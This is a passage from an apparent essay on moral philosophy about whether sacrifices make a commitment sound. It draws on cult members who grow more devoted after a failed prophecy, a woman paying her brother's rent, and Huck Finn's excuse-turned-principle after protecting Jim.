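But making sacrifices for a commitment doesn't guarantee that it is sound. In another commentary, Neil Levy mentions cults whose members become more devoted after a prophecy fails, apparently because they need to explain why they have given so much. They live up to their beliefs more strictly than most people do, but every sacrifice makes it harder to admit a mistake. When Nora paid her brother's rent, she learned something about him that could also have changed her mind about the principle. If each payment had only made her more determined to believe she had been right, she would have been more like the cult members.

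Many excuses never become principles that people live by. After lying to the armed men to protect Jim, Huck Finn reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in. He sees no use in learning to do right when it is troublesome and the reward is the same, so he resolves always to do whatever comes handiest. This is a terrible principle, and it would have excused betraying Jim as easily as protecting him. But Huck does not live by it, and when he sits down to write to Miss Watson, he is worrying about right and wrong again.
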